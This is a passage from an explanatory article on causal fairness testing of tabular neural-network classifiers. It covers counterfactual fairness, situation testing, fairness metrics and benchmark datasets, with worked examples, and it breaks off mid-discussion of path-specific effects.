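# Causal Fairness Testing and Repair of Neural Networks

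## Causal graphs and measures of unfairness

Causal fairness testing searches for cases in which a trained model discriminates, using a diagram of the causal relationships among people's features. Engineers then repair the model by changing it so that it discriminates less. The models are mostly neural networks that read one row of a table (a person's age, occupation, savings and so on) and return a yes or no decision about, for example, a loan, a job interview or release on bail. The concern is that the decision depends on a *protected attribute*, a feature such as race, sex or age on which decisions should not discriminate.

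An applicant's sex can influence a neural network's loan decisions directly or indirectly. The influence is direct when sex is an input and training has given it some weight. It is indirect when sex affects the applicant's occupation, working hours and income, which the network also uses as inputs. Deleting the sex column removes only the direct influence. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) called this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", ineffective because the remaining features can often predict the missing one. It is less clear whether the indirect influence should be removed completely, since income is relevant to whether a borrower repays.

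Research on this problem draws on software engineering for ways of finding inputs that reveal unfairness, and on statistics and machine learning for definitions of which inputs to look for. Software engineers treat unfairness as a kind of bug, and fairness testing means running the program on chosen inputs until the bug shows. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced an early tool, Themis, which fills in the unprotected features at random, varies the protected ones and counts how often the output changes. A later survey, also titled *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gathered 100 papers and found that 89% of the work dated from 2019 or later. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers started by asking what it would mean for a protected attribute to cause a decision. The best-known answer is counterfactual fairness, proposed by Kusner and colleagues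 in 2017, which requires that a prediction stay the same in an imagined world where the person's protected attribute had another value. *FairPFN* (2025) points out that the original version requires comprehensive knowledge of the causal model.

### A graph with three variables

A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with no cycles. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses the example of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to be admitted. The graph has three variables: the applicant's gender A, the department D, and the decision Ŷ. (Y without the hat will denote the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repays.) Gender may influence the decision directly (A → Ŷ) and through the choice of department (A → D → Ŷ). A *descendant* of A is any variable that A influences,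 directly or through other variables, so D and Ŷ are both descendants of A. D is also a *mediator*, a descendant that carries an effect of the protected attribute, here gender, to the decision.

The graph leaves out how strong these influences are. A *structural causal model* supplies that. It consists of the graph, an equation for each variable, and a probability distribution over background factors that nobody recorded. With coefficients that fit the Berkeley gap, the equations are:

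- A ← 1 if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
- D ← 1 if U₂ < 0.5 + 0.2·A, otherwise 0
- Ŷ ← 1 if U₃ < 0.1 + 0·A + 0.7·D, otherwise 0

Each U is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A = 1 means the applicant is a man, D = 1 means the department is a science department, and Ŷ = 1 means the applicant is admitted. U₂ represents the applicant's own leaning towards science, and U₃ represents the impression left at interview, where a lower number is better. Men choose science with probability 0.7 and women with probability 0.5, so the model admits 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 59% of men and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 45% of women.

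An *intervention*, written do(A = 1), sets a variable from outside and lets its effects follow. It replaces the equation for A with A ← 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. A *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same individual if one variable had been different, with the background factors unchanged. Suppose a woman has U₂ = 0.6 and U₃ = 0.5. She applies to an arts department because U₂ is above the science threshold of 0.5, and the university rejects her because U₃ is above the admission threshold of 0.1. Under do(A = 1), the science threshold rises to 0.7, so she applies to science, the admission threshold becomes 0.8, and she is admitted. If we had changed her gender but kept her in the arts department, she would still have been rejected. Fairness researchers use both tests that let the department change with gender and tests that hold it fixed, and the two can disagree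 about the same person.

In this model the coefficient on A in the last line is zero, so the whole gap passes through the choice of department. If that coefficient were 0.14 and the one on D were zero, the university would admit 24% of men and 10% of women. The gap would still be 14 points, but the discrimination would be entirely direct. The gap alone therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. This is the main argument for considering causes, and Plečko and Bareinboim argue more generally that statistical measures of disparity cannot separate the mechanisms behind it, however much data there is.

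Analysts rarely have the equations, so a graph is a more realistic starting point. Most of a graph's assumptions are in its missing arrows. Drawing A → Ŷ means only that gender may influence the decision (in the first model above it does not), whereas omitting the arrow rules that influence out. Features can also be associated with the protected attribute without descending from it. In Plečko and Bareinboim's graph of criminal-justice records from Florida, race may influence a defendant's juvenile offences, prior offences and degree of charge, which are therefore mediators. Age and gender do not descend from race, though they may share an unrecorded common cause with it, known as a *hidden confounder*. A counterfactual change of race would therefore update the offence counts but not age.

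All of this describes the world that produced the data. Some repair methods instead build a causal model of the network's own neurons. The correctness of either model is no evidence that the other is correct.

### Correlation and the direction of arrows

The same data can fit several causal graphs. Suppose that of 100 loan applicants, 40 have a permanent job and own a home, 40 have neither, 10 have only the job, and 10 have only the home. Half of all applicants own a home, but 80% of those with a permanent job do. Likewise, half have a permanent job, but 80% of homeowners do. If having a permanent job leads to home ownership, then giving everyone a permanent job would raise ownership from 50% to 80%. If owning a home helps people get permanent jobs instead, the same intervention would leave ownership at 50%. The counts are consistent with both explanations, and with a third in which family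 wealth leads to both permanent jobs and home ownership.

Hardt and colleagues constructed two lending worlds to show that more variables do not necessarily help identify unfairness. In the first, the protected attribute is correlated with repayment, and repayment is correlated with some record of financial activity. The most accurate score adds the protected attribute to that record, which looks like profiling. In the second, the protected attribute is correlated with wealth, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment. The most accurate score is wealth. Most people would judge the two scores differently, yet the joint distribution of outcome, protected attribute and score is identical in both worlds, so any test that uses only those three variables gives the same result. Access to the features does not distinguish the two cases either, unless someone adds assumptions about what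 the features mean.

Some of those assumptions are easy to justify, such as the assumption that a person's job does not cause their age. But an algorithm that infers a graph from data applies such constraints only if a person adds them, so the results can be odd. In *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, Du and Chen (2025) report a graph for a US census dataset in which age influences marital status, which in turn influences gender.

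### Measures for groups

Researchers divide fairness measures into two families. *Group fairness* compares how a model treats different demographic groups as wholes. *Individual fairness* compares how it treats similar people. The group measures need only a table of counts, such as this invented one for 200 loan applicants:

| | Repays, approved | Repays, refused | Defaults, approved | Defaults, refused |
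|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (A = 1) | 48 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Women (A = 0) | 35 | 15 | 10 | 40 |

The *statistical parity difference* is the gap in approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = 45/100 − 60/100 = −0.15

The *equal opportunity difference* is the same gap among people who do repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) = 35/50 − 48/60 = −0.10

*Accuracy* is the share of decisions that match the true outcome:

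P(Ŷ = Y) = (48 + 28 + 35 + 40)/200 = 0.755

Zero means parity on the first two measures, and a negative value means that the model favours men. The measures can give different results for the same model. In the table, 60 men and 50 women repay, so a network that predicted every outcome correctly would have an accuracy of 1, an equal opportunity difference of 0 and a statistical parity difference of −0.10. Hardt and colleagues criticise statistical parity because a perfect predictor can fail it, and because a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified men and unqualified women in equal proportion. They proposed equal opportunity as a better criterion, but it treats the recorded outcomes as correct even when they are biased.

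Sign conventions vary. The toolkit *AI Fairness 360* (2018) subtracts in the order shown here, and gives −0.1974 for the gap between women's and men's rates of high income in a census dataset, before any model is trained on it. Du and Chen take absolute values. The desired value also depends on the purpose. Someone repairing a network wants these differences near zero, but someone comparing *test generators*, the algorithms that search for discriminatory inputs by altering existing ones, wants a large difference among the generated inputs. A large difference there means the generator has exposed more of the problem. An invented applicant also has no repayment history, so calculating an equal opportunity difference on generated inputs requires assuming an outcome.

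### Measures for individuals

A *discriminatory instance* is an input whose decision changes under whichever test is in use. In Du and Chen's illustration, a model predicts that a 23-year-old earns less than $50,000; change the age to 33, leave every other feature alone, and the prediction flips. That is a discriminatory instance under the *attribute-only test*, which changes the protected attribute and holds the rest fixed. The usual summary figure is the share of generated inputs that are discriminatory instances:

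share = I / S

where S is the number of distinct inputs a generator produced and I the number of those that are discriminatory instances.

This share depends on the generator as well as the network, and it does not measure the proportion of real people whom the network would treat unfairly. The census dataset has 45,222 usable records but 4.81 billion possible inputs, and a generator searches the possible inputs for cases of unfair treatment. Du and Chen ran six existing generators against a five-layer network trained on this dataset, with gender as the protected attribute and 10,000 inputs per generator, and the shares ranged from 22.6% to 32.5%. Comparisons therefore make sense only when the generator and its budget stay the same.

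Neither family of measures can replace the other. In the first Berkeley model, changing only an applicant's gender never changes the result, so the share of discriminatory instances under the attribute-only test is zero, but the gap between groups is still 14 points. Conversely, if half of each sex owns a home, a network that approves only men who own and women who rent has an approval rate of 50% for both sexes, but every applicant would get the opposite decision if only their sex were different.

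### The benchmark datasets

Most experiments use a few public tabular datasets. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness and found Adult in 118, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still uses all three. Researchers most often study sex, race and age as protected attributes, according to *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026).

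Adult, the census dataset in the examples above, comes from the US Current Population Survey of March 1994. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Few people need that prediction, and both accuracy and fairness are sensitive to the income threshold.

The COMPAS dataset holds records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the commercial risk tool COMPAS scored in 2013 and 2014. The task is to predict whether they reoffend within two years, but the labels record re-arrest, which depends on where the police patrol. A network can therefore reach an equal opportunity difference of zero on COMPAS and still be unfair to people from heavily policed neighbourhoods.

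German Credit contains 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Its flaw is worse for measuring unfairness, because nobody can recover an applicant's sex from the data. One column records sex and marital status together, and one of its codes covers women who are or have been married as well as single men. *AI Fairness 360* nevertheless lists sex as a protected attribute for this dataset. A correction appeared in 2019, but Fabris and colleagues found researchers making the same mistake years later.

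The choice of dataset also changes which method looks best. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled 44 tabular datasets and tested seven bias-reduction methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. No method was consistently best, and in many cases the intervention changed the scores by 0.01 or less.

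## How a causal graph decides whether an input is discriminatory

The attribute-only test changes a person's protected attribute and keeps the rest of their record fixed. The *graph-based test* also recomputes every feature that descends from the attribute in the causal graph, and an input is a discriminatory instance if the decision then changes.

### The attribute-only test

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou set out the attribute-only test in *Fairness Testing*. Their *causal discrimination score* is the share of all possible inputs that are discriminatory instances under it:

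score = D / N

where N is the number of possible inputs, and D is the number whose output changes under some other value of the protected attribute. The tester does not need to know whether an applicant deserves the loan, because a difference between the two outputs is itself the failure. This makes the test easy to automate.

Their tool Themis estimates the score from random inputs. If a share p of the first r inputs turn out to be discriminatory, the margin of error is

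z · √(p(1 − p)/r)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Themis stops once the margin is small enough. With p = 0.1, about 3,500 inputs give a margin of one percentage point, which is a tiny sample of the billions of possible inputs in a dataset like Adult.

Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 classifiers for the Adult and German Credit datasets, including 12 designed to avoid discrimination. One of the 12, a decision tree for Adult designed to be fair with respect to gender, predicted high incomes for men and women at rates that differed by only 0.52 percentage points. Yet changing gender alone reversed 11.27% of its predictions, and changing race alone reversed 38.40%. Except for logistic regression, the ordinary methods typically discriminated less than the ones designed to be fair.

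Software engineers reasonably call this test "causal" because running a program twice with one input altered is a controlled experiment on the program. The experiment requires no graph of the features and does not show how they influence one another. In effect, the tester assumes a graph in which the decision is the protected attribute's only descendant. In *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) borrow the term "causal fairness" from Galhotra and colleagues and define a network as fair if its output does not depend on the inputs someone has chosen as sensitive. They mention that a causal model may guide this choice, but the test itself does not use one.

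Urban and colleagues also replace sampling with proof. Suppose a network refuses loans above $10,000 to people over 60 and approves everything else. Their analysis works backwards from each output to the inputs that lead to it, and then ignores age. Refusals now cover all amounts above $10,000, and approvals cover every amount. The two regions overlap above $10,000, so age can change the decision there. Below $10,000 there is no overlap, which proves the network is fair there. The proof takes much longer for larger networks. On Adult, the best configuration covered 99.9% of the possible inputs in an hour and a half for a network with 20 hidden neurons, but only 24% in almost ten hours for one with 320.

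The attribute-only test changes one feature without changing the features correlated with it, which Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge may produce inputs that do not represent real people. They give the example of education, which correlates with age. Neither more samples nor a proof can remove this weakness.

Random sampling also hides indirect discrimination. The Berkeley model has a 14-point gap between groups but a causal discrimination score of zero. If a tester draws gender and department independently, as Themis does, the gap disappears from the test inputs but remains among the real applicants. This is consistent with Galhotra and colleagues' proof that the gap can never exceed the score, because the proof measures the gap over all possible inputs.

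### Counterfactual fairness

The graph-based test is an application of a definition by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A predictor Ŷ is *counterfactually fair* if, for every person with features X = x and protected attribute A = a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every value a′ that A can take. U stands for the background factors, and the subscript A←a′ means that the prediction follows the intervention do(A = a′). Both sides condition on the same facts about the person, namely x and a. The right-hand side therefore describes this person with a different value of A, which is different from describing a typical member of the other group.

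Computing the right-hand side takes three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the background factors. The person's record shows which values of U are possible and how probable each one is.
2. Change the attribute, by replacing the equation for A with A ← a′.
3. Recompute the descendants of A from their equations, using the inferred U, and feed the result to the network.

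In simple models, the first step gives one exact value for U. In others, it leaves several possible values, so the person has several possible counterfactuals. If the network always gives the same decision for the same input, the left-hand side of the definition is either 0 or 1. The right-hand side must equal it, so every possible counterfactual must receive the same decision as the person.

Counterfactual fairness has to hold for each person separately, so one person's advantage cannot cancel another's disadvantage. This answers an objection from Galhotra and colleagues, who describe the definition as a comparison between the output distributions of two populations and argue that a lender could satisfy it by favouring some members of a group and disfavouring other, similar members.

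The stronger objection is that the three steps require the full causal model. According to the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), Kusner and colleagues assumed they had one. They estimated the distribution of the unrecorded variables from the data, generated a counterfactual for each individual, and compared the distributions of predictions for the actual and counterfactual samples. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the real graph is often unknown.

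Sometimes the graph is enough without the equations. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that do not descend from A. Changing A leaves those features, and therefore the decision, unchanged. The converse is false, because a predictor may use descendants of A and still be fair if their dependence on A cancels out.

Their example of cancellation is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that leaves out race, the protected attribute, and prices on car colour alone therefore unfairly overcharges members of that race. If the relationships are linear, an insurer that uses both colour and race can avoid this by subtracting the part of the colour preference that comes from race, which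 leaves a measure of aggressiveness.

Counterfactual fairness can also rule out a perfectly accurate predictor. Suppose a prejudiced employer turns down a qualified applicant because of race, and the applicant then defaults on a loan. A network that predicts the default is correct, and perfect predictions satisfy equal opportunity. But with a different race the applicant would have had the job and might have repaid, so the prediction depends on race. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence because they want to keep historical bias in the outcomes out of the decisions. Others may say that the employer discriminated and the lender did not. The disagreement is about which causal paths count as unfair.

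### One applicant, two networks

The two tests can give opposite results for the same person. Let A = 1 for women and 0 for men, and suppose that the number of years an applicant has worked is

X = 10 − 3A + U

so that being a woman costs three years of work experience, and U covers everything else. Consider a woman who has worked for six years. The equation gives 6 = 10 − 3 + U, so U = −1. Setting A to 0 and keeping U gives X = 10 − 1 = 9. Her male counterfactual has worked for nine years.

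Network 1 approves applicants if X is at least 8. Network 2 approves them if X + 3A is at least 8.

| | Actual decision (A = 1, X = 6) | Attribute-only test (A = 0, X = 6) | Graph-based test (A = 0, X = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1: X ≥ 8 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Network 2: X + 3A ≥ 8 | Approve | Refuse | Approve |

For Network 1, she is a discriminatory instance under the graph-based test only. For Network 2, she is one under the attribute-only test only.

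For both networks, the two tests disagree about every woman with at least five but fewer than eight years of work. Network 1 never uses A, so it always passes the attribute-only test, but the graph-based test flags its treatment of these women. Network 2 adds back the three years that the causal model subtracts for being a woman. The result, X + 3A, equals 10 + U for both sexes and does not depend on A, so Network 2 always passes the graph-based test. The attribute-only test flags its treatment of the same women.

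Which network is fairer depends on why women have worked for fewer years and whether the lender should take that reason into account. In practice, many automated decision systems are not allowed to use the protected attribute as an input (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2023, *Counterfactual Situation Testing*). Such a rule would exclude Network 2, the only one of the two that is counterfactually fair.

The graph-based result also depends on the number 3 in the equation. If being a woman reduced time worked by only one year, this applicant's counterfactual would have worked for seven years, Network 1 would refuse him as well, and the test would find no discrimination against her. Errors in such numbers don't affect the attribute-only test because it uses no equation.

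### Comparing groups of similar people

A comparison between one person and one computed counterfactual is weak evidence for a complaint. Courts often want to know whether the complainant's treatment was isolated or part of a pattern. Situation testing, a legal tool that Thanh and colleagues adapted to datasets in 2011, therefore compares several people. When a bank has refused a woman, an investigator finds the women and the men whose records are most similar to hers and checks whether the bank refused the women more often.

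Alvarez and Ruggieri object that this comparison holds everything except sex equal, as the attribute-only test does. Following the legal scholar Kohler-Hausmann, they argue that if being a woman has lowered someone's salary, then men with the same salary are not her equals, because she had to make more effort to reach it. Their alternative, *counterfactual situation testing*, compares her with men who resemble her counterfactual. It works as follows:

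1. Compute the complainant's male counterfactual from the causal model.
2. Find the k women in the dataset whose records are closest to hers. The distance between two records is an average over the features, excluding the protected attribute. A categorical feature contributes 0 if it matches and 1 if it does not, and a numerical feature contributes the difference divided by the feature's range.
3. Find the k men whose records are closest to the counterfactual's, using the same distance.
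4. Subtract the men's refusal rate p_m from the women's refusal rate p_w. A positive difference, Δp = p_w − p_m, is potential evidence of discrimination.
5. Calculate the lower end of a confidence interval for the difference:

Δp − z · √((p_w(1 − p_w) + p_m(1 − p_m))/k)

At a significance level of 5%, z is 1.645. If the result is above zero, the difference is statistically significant. The investigator may add the complainant and her counterfactual to their respective groups, in which case k + 1 replaces k.

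The people in both groups and the decisions about them are real. The causal model supplies only the point around which the investigator searches for men.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in a longer paper with the same main title, give results for groups of 16. In one case, the bank refused 56% of the women and none of the men. The difference is 0.56, with a lower limit of 0.36, so the case is significant. In another, the bank refused all of the women and 94% of the men. The lower limit is −0.04, so the difference could easily be chance, even though the bank refused the complainant and would have approved her counterfactual.

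The method was tested on two decision rules. The first is for an invented bank with 5,000 applicants, 1,712 of them women. The equations reduce women's salaries and account balances, and the bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. The second is an invented admissions rule for a top US law school, applied to survey data on 21,790 real applicants. It uses only grades and test scores and admits about 2.3% of the applicants. Neither rule uses race or sex, so the attribute-only test would find no discriminatory instances in either.

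The table gives the number of cases for k = 15, with the number that are statistically significant in brackets. For counterfactual fairness, a case is a person whom the rule refuses but whose counterfactual it approves.

| Method | Bank, women | Law school, non-white applicants | Law school, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | 55 (44) | 33 (28) | 77 (57) |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 (272) | 256 (244) | 78 (43) |
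| Counterfactual fairness | 376 (241) | 231 (190) | 56 (20) |
| Counterfactual situation testing, with the complainant and her counterfactual in the groups | 420 (272) | 286 (244) | 99 (54) |

At the bank, counterfactual situation testing found five times as many cases as ordinary situation testing, because the ordinary version compared refused women with men who were also too poor for a loan. In the cases that only the counterfactual version found, the bank had refused 92% of the women, 99% of the men with records like the complainant's, and 5% of the men with records like her counterfactual's.

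The bank's rule depends only on salary and balance, so a man and a woman with exactly the same figures always get the same decision. The 55 cases that ordinary situation testing found must therefore come from inexact matches near the threshold. In those cases, the men in the comparison earned $96,182 on average and the women $94,372.

The law school results are less favourable to the new method. For race, it found almost eight times as many cases as situation testing, but for sex the totals were nearly the same, and ordinary situation testing found more significant cases. The counterfactual version has an advantage only when the assumed equations move the counterfactual far from the complainant. The results therefore depend on the causal model as well as the decision rule. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge this and describe the model as an agreed view of the problem, which need not be the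 only correct one.

They also report that their method finds discrimination even when a classifier is counterfactually fair. For example, Network 1 refuses both a woman who has worked for 4.5 years and her counterfactual, who has worked for 7.5, so its decision about her is counterfactually fair. But suppose that 4 of the 10 men closest to the counterfactual have worked for eight years or more, which puts them above the threshold for approval. Network 1 approves those four and refuses all of the women near the complainant, so the difference in refusal rates is 0.4 and the lower limit is about 0.15.

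The same thing can happen when the network approves both the complainant and her counterfactual, as it did at the bank. When the groups included these two people, the method flagged 44 cases that counterfactual fairness did not. In these cases the men's groups, which include the counterfactual, contained no refusals, so the bank would have approved all 44 counterfactuals. Since counterfactual fairness did not flag these cases, the bank must have approved the 44 women too, although on average it refused about a third of the women near them. This may be useful to an auditor looking for a pattern, but the 44 women themselves seem to have no grounds for complaint.

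The choice of k affects what the method measures. As k grows, the groups include people less similar to the complainant, until they contain every woman and every man in the dataset. The difference in refusal rates is then the gap between the sexes, which is a group measure. At the bank, the number of cases rose from 288 to 534 as k went from 15 to 250. Alvarez and Ruggieri expect the legal context to determine k, and mention that 30 is common in situation testing outside computing.

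The method can handle two protected attributes in two ways. *Multiple discrimination* means a non-white woman has a case as a woman and, separately, a case as a non-white person. *Intersectional discrimination* means she has a case as a non-white woman, compared with everyone else. According to Alvarez and Ruggieri, EU law recognises only multiple discrimination. In the law school data with k = 15, they found 8 cases of multiple discrimination (4 of them significant) and 130 of intersectional discrimination, all significant. They conclude that testing for multiple discrimination does not capture intersectional discrimination.

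The definitions may partly explain the size of the gap. Someone disadvantaged only because of race doesn't meet the definition of multiple discrimination, which requires a case on both attributes, but could still meet the definition of intersectional discrimination. The rate of intersectional cases among non-white women (7.1%) is close to the rate of cases based on race alone among all non-white applicants (7.3%).

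### Comparing whole distributions

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing for Causal Fairness*, apply a statistical test to all of a network's outputs at once. They run the network on a set of records, run it again with a protected attribute changed, and ask whether the two sets of outputs have nearly the same distribution. If D is the distance between the distributions, the null hypothesis is that the network is fair:

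H₀: D ≤ ε, against H₁: D > ε

The tolerance ε is there because exact equality is too strict. In the paper's example, a language model rates photographs of men at 73% and photographs of women at 73.5%. This would count as unfair under exact equality, although few people would call it unfair.

To measure the distance they use a *kernel*, a function that gives the similarity between two outputs, up to some maximum K. Call the original distribution P and the altered one Q. Let s_PP be the average similarity between two independent outputs from P, s_QQ the same for Q, and s_PQ the average similarity between an output from P and one from Q. Then

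D = (s_PP + s_QQ − 2·s_PQ) / (4K − s_PP − s_QQ)

D is 0 when the distributions are identical (for a suitable kernel) and never exceeds 1. With m outputs in each set, the test rejects fairness if the estimate of D exceeds ε + z·σ/√m, where σ is the estimated standard deviation. Fu and colleagues prove that the probability that the test detects a network whose true distance is above ε approaches 1 as m grows.

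They suggest ε = 0 for highly sensitive matters such as race, a value up to 0.1 for sex, and more than 0.1 for age. These values limit D, which can be much smaller than the difference in approval rates. The simplest kernel for yes-or-no decisions is 1 if two decisions match and 0 if they do not. With this kernel, a network that approves 60% of applicants with the original attribute and 45% with the altered one has s_PP = 0.52, s_QQ = 0.505 and s_PQ = 0.49, so D = 0.045/2.975, or about 0.015. A network that approved 68% in one case and 32% in the other would have a D of 0.09, and would count as fair with ε = 0.1. Other kernels would give other values of D, so a choice of ε means little unless the kernel is also given.

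Pooling the outputs also lets opposite effects cancel. The earlier network approves only men who own their homes and women who rent. Changing everyone's sex reverses every decision, but D is zero because the overall approval rate does not change. Galhotra and colleagues' objection to counterfactual fairness is valid here.

Fu and colleagues' test uses no causal graph of the features. They write the change as an intervention, do(a → a′), but change only the protected input and keep the others fixed. They explain that, in practice, an intervention usually means removing the attribute or replacing it with noise. Their method is therefore a version of the attribute-only test that applies to whole distributions. Network 1 would pass at any tolerance because it does not use the applicant's sex.

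The experiments involved three types of neural network and several datasets, including student grades, obesity levels and the credit risk of 32,581 borrowers. Fu and colleagues tested each sensitive attribute, removed the ones that failed, and compared the resulting models with one that used every attribute and one that used no sensitive attributes. On the student and obesity data, tolerances of 0 and 0.1 gave results similar to removing all the sensitive attributes, with less unfairness and lower accuracy than the model that used every attribute. A tolerance of 0.3 left about as much unfairness as using every attribute, with similar accuracy except on the obesity data. These results show that the tolerance controls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but not that the test can find indirect discrimination, since removing a column leaves its descendants in the data.

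They also compared their method with IFair, which builds a partial causal graph from data and expert knowledge. Their method did slightly worse on the student and credit data, and they take the small difference as proof that both methods detected the same unfair attributes. The small difference does not prove this, because two models can have similar accuracy and unfairness while relying on different features.

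## Which causal paths count as unfair

Counterfactual fairness does not distinguish between the causal paths from the protected attribute to the decision. In the Berkeley model, gender affects admission only through the choice of department, yet the admissions rule is still counterfactually unfair. Many people would disagree with that verdict. Chiappa and Gillam (2018) say in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* that the effect of gender through department choice is not unfair. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) point out in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* that, in the real Berkeley data, women were slightly more likely than men to be admitted after accounting for department.

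Counterfactual fairness also considers only the total effect, so opposite effects can cancel. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, discusses an example from Plečko and Bareinboim in which one gender performs one unit worse on average and the employer adds one unit to that gender's pay. Gender then has no total effect on pay, even though the employer uses it to set pay. Plečko and Bareinboim see this as a weakness of the definition. Silva, a coauthor of the original counterfactual fairness paper, replies that the definition was meant for building predictors, not for auditing salaries, and that the paper already called for versions that treat paths separately.

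### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

*Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates for all groups, meaning a statistical parity difference of zero. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that the two definitions are basically equivalent, and they prove one theorem in each direction. If they are right, the causal model adds very little.

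The first theorem is that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. With A = 1 for men and A = 0 for women, the argument is:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ_{A←1} = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ_{A←1} = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The first step applies counterfactual fairness, averaged over all women. The second assumes that the background factors are independent of sex, so that women, had they been men, would resemble the actual men. The third holds because setting A to 1 changes nothing for people whose A is already 1. A counterfactually fair university would therefore have to admit men and women at equal rates, whatever departments they chose. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for the Berkeley graph without hidden confounders.

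The second step often fails. In the Florida graph, race is associated with age but does not cause it. Suppose that 60% of one racial group and 40% of another are under 30, and a network classes only people under 30 as high-risk, and all of them. The network is counterfactually fair because age does not descend from race, but the groups' high-risk rates differ by 20 percentage points. Rosenblatt and Witter defend the independence assumption by arguing that the background factors represent what is within a person's control, and that a person's worth should not depend on race. This argument explains why independence is desirable but does not show that it holds.

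In the opposite direction, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and construct a counterfactually fair one. They treat the first predictor's output as the person's background factor and define a new predictor that returns this factor. Changing the protected attribute doesn't change the new prediction, because they have defined the factor as something the attribute does not influence. Silva objects that this confuses a mathematical construct with a real cause.

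The earlier network, which approves only men who own their homes and women who rent, satisfies demographic parity. It is counterfactually unfair if sex has no influence on home ownership, but counterfactually fair under Rosenblatt and Witter's construction. For real applicants, the latter would hold only if every man who owns a home would have rented had he been a woman, and every man who rents would have owned. The data cannot rule this out, but it is implausible.

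Rosenblatt and Witter say that they choose the causal model themselves. Their second theorem is correct for a model built to suit the predictor, but it does not apply to a model meant to describe the applicants.

Silva's own counterexample also applies to the equation for years worked, X = 10 − 3A + U, which assumes that a woman would have had the same U if she had been a man. Suppose instead that each person has two values of U, one for life as a woman and one for life as a man, with a correlation of ρ. The records look the same whatever ρ is, because each person is observed as only one sex. Network 2, which uses X + 3A, satisfies demographic parity in every case. It is counterfactually fair if ρ = 1, but not if ρ = 0, because a woman's six years of work then give no information about how long she would have worked as a man. Even an experiment that assigned sex at random could not measure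 ρ. Counterfactual fairness is therefore a stronger claim about individuals than demographic parity, and part of it cannot be tested.

The first theorem is still useful for checking the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter tested predictors from the original counterfactual fairness paper on law school data. One predictor used an inferred "knowledge" variable and showed no detectable difference between groups defined by race and sex (p = 0.95). Another used the part of each student's grades and test scores that race and sex did not explain. It was also supposed to be counterfactually fair, but its predictions clearly differed between groups (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). Silva replies that such results mean little if the causal model is wrong. But the check can detect a wrong model, because if the graph has no confounders, a supposedly fair predictor should not show a gap.

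### Labelling variables

One way to accept some influences and reject others is to label the variables that carry them. Kilbertus and colleagues define two labels:

- A *resolving variable* is a descendant of the protected attribute whose dependence on the attribute we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if some causal path leads to it from the attribute without passing through a resolving variable.
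- A *proxy variable* is a descendant of the attribute that should not affect the decision, such as a person's name. A decision exhibits *potential proxy discrimination* if some causal path from the attribute passes through a proxy.

A path that nobody has justified or objected to is suspect under the definition based on resolving variables but acceptable under the one based on proxies. For example, if nobody labels the department in the Berkeley graph, the path through it counts as discrimination under the first definition but not under the second.

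Kilbertus and colleagues use the first definition to distinguish the two lending scenarios that Hardt and colleagues constructed. If wealth is a resolving variable, the score based on wealth shows no unresolved discrimination, but the score that adds the protected attribute does.

A path through a proxy is only "potential" discrimination because a network can cancel its effect. The stricter definition of no *proxy discrimination* is

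P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′ of the proxy P. For example, let P = 1 for applicants with foreign-sounding names, and suppose that such a name costs an applicant two years of work experience because employers reject it. A score that gives one point per year of experience must then add two points for such a name. Ethnicity may also affect experience in ways that have nothing to do with names, and this definition permits those effects.

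### Labelling paths

Labels on variables are too coarse when a fair path and an unfair path lead to the same variable. Suppose a lender looks at savings S, in thousands of dollars, where

S = 3X − 5A + V

X is the number of years worked, A = 1 for women, and V covers everything else. The savings figure contains two effects. People who have worked longer have saved more, and women have saved $5,000 less than men after the same number of years. A regulator might accept the first effect but not the second.

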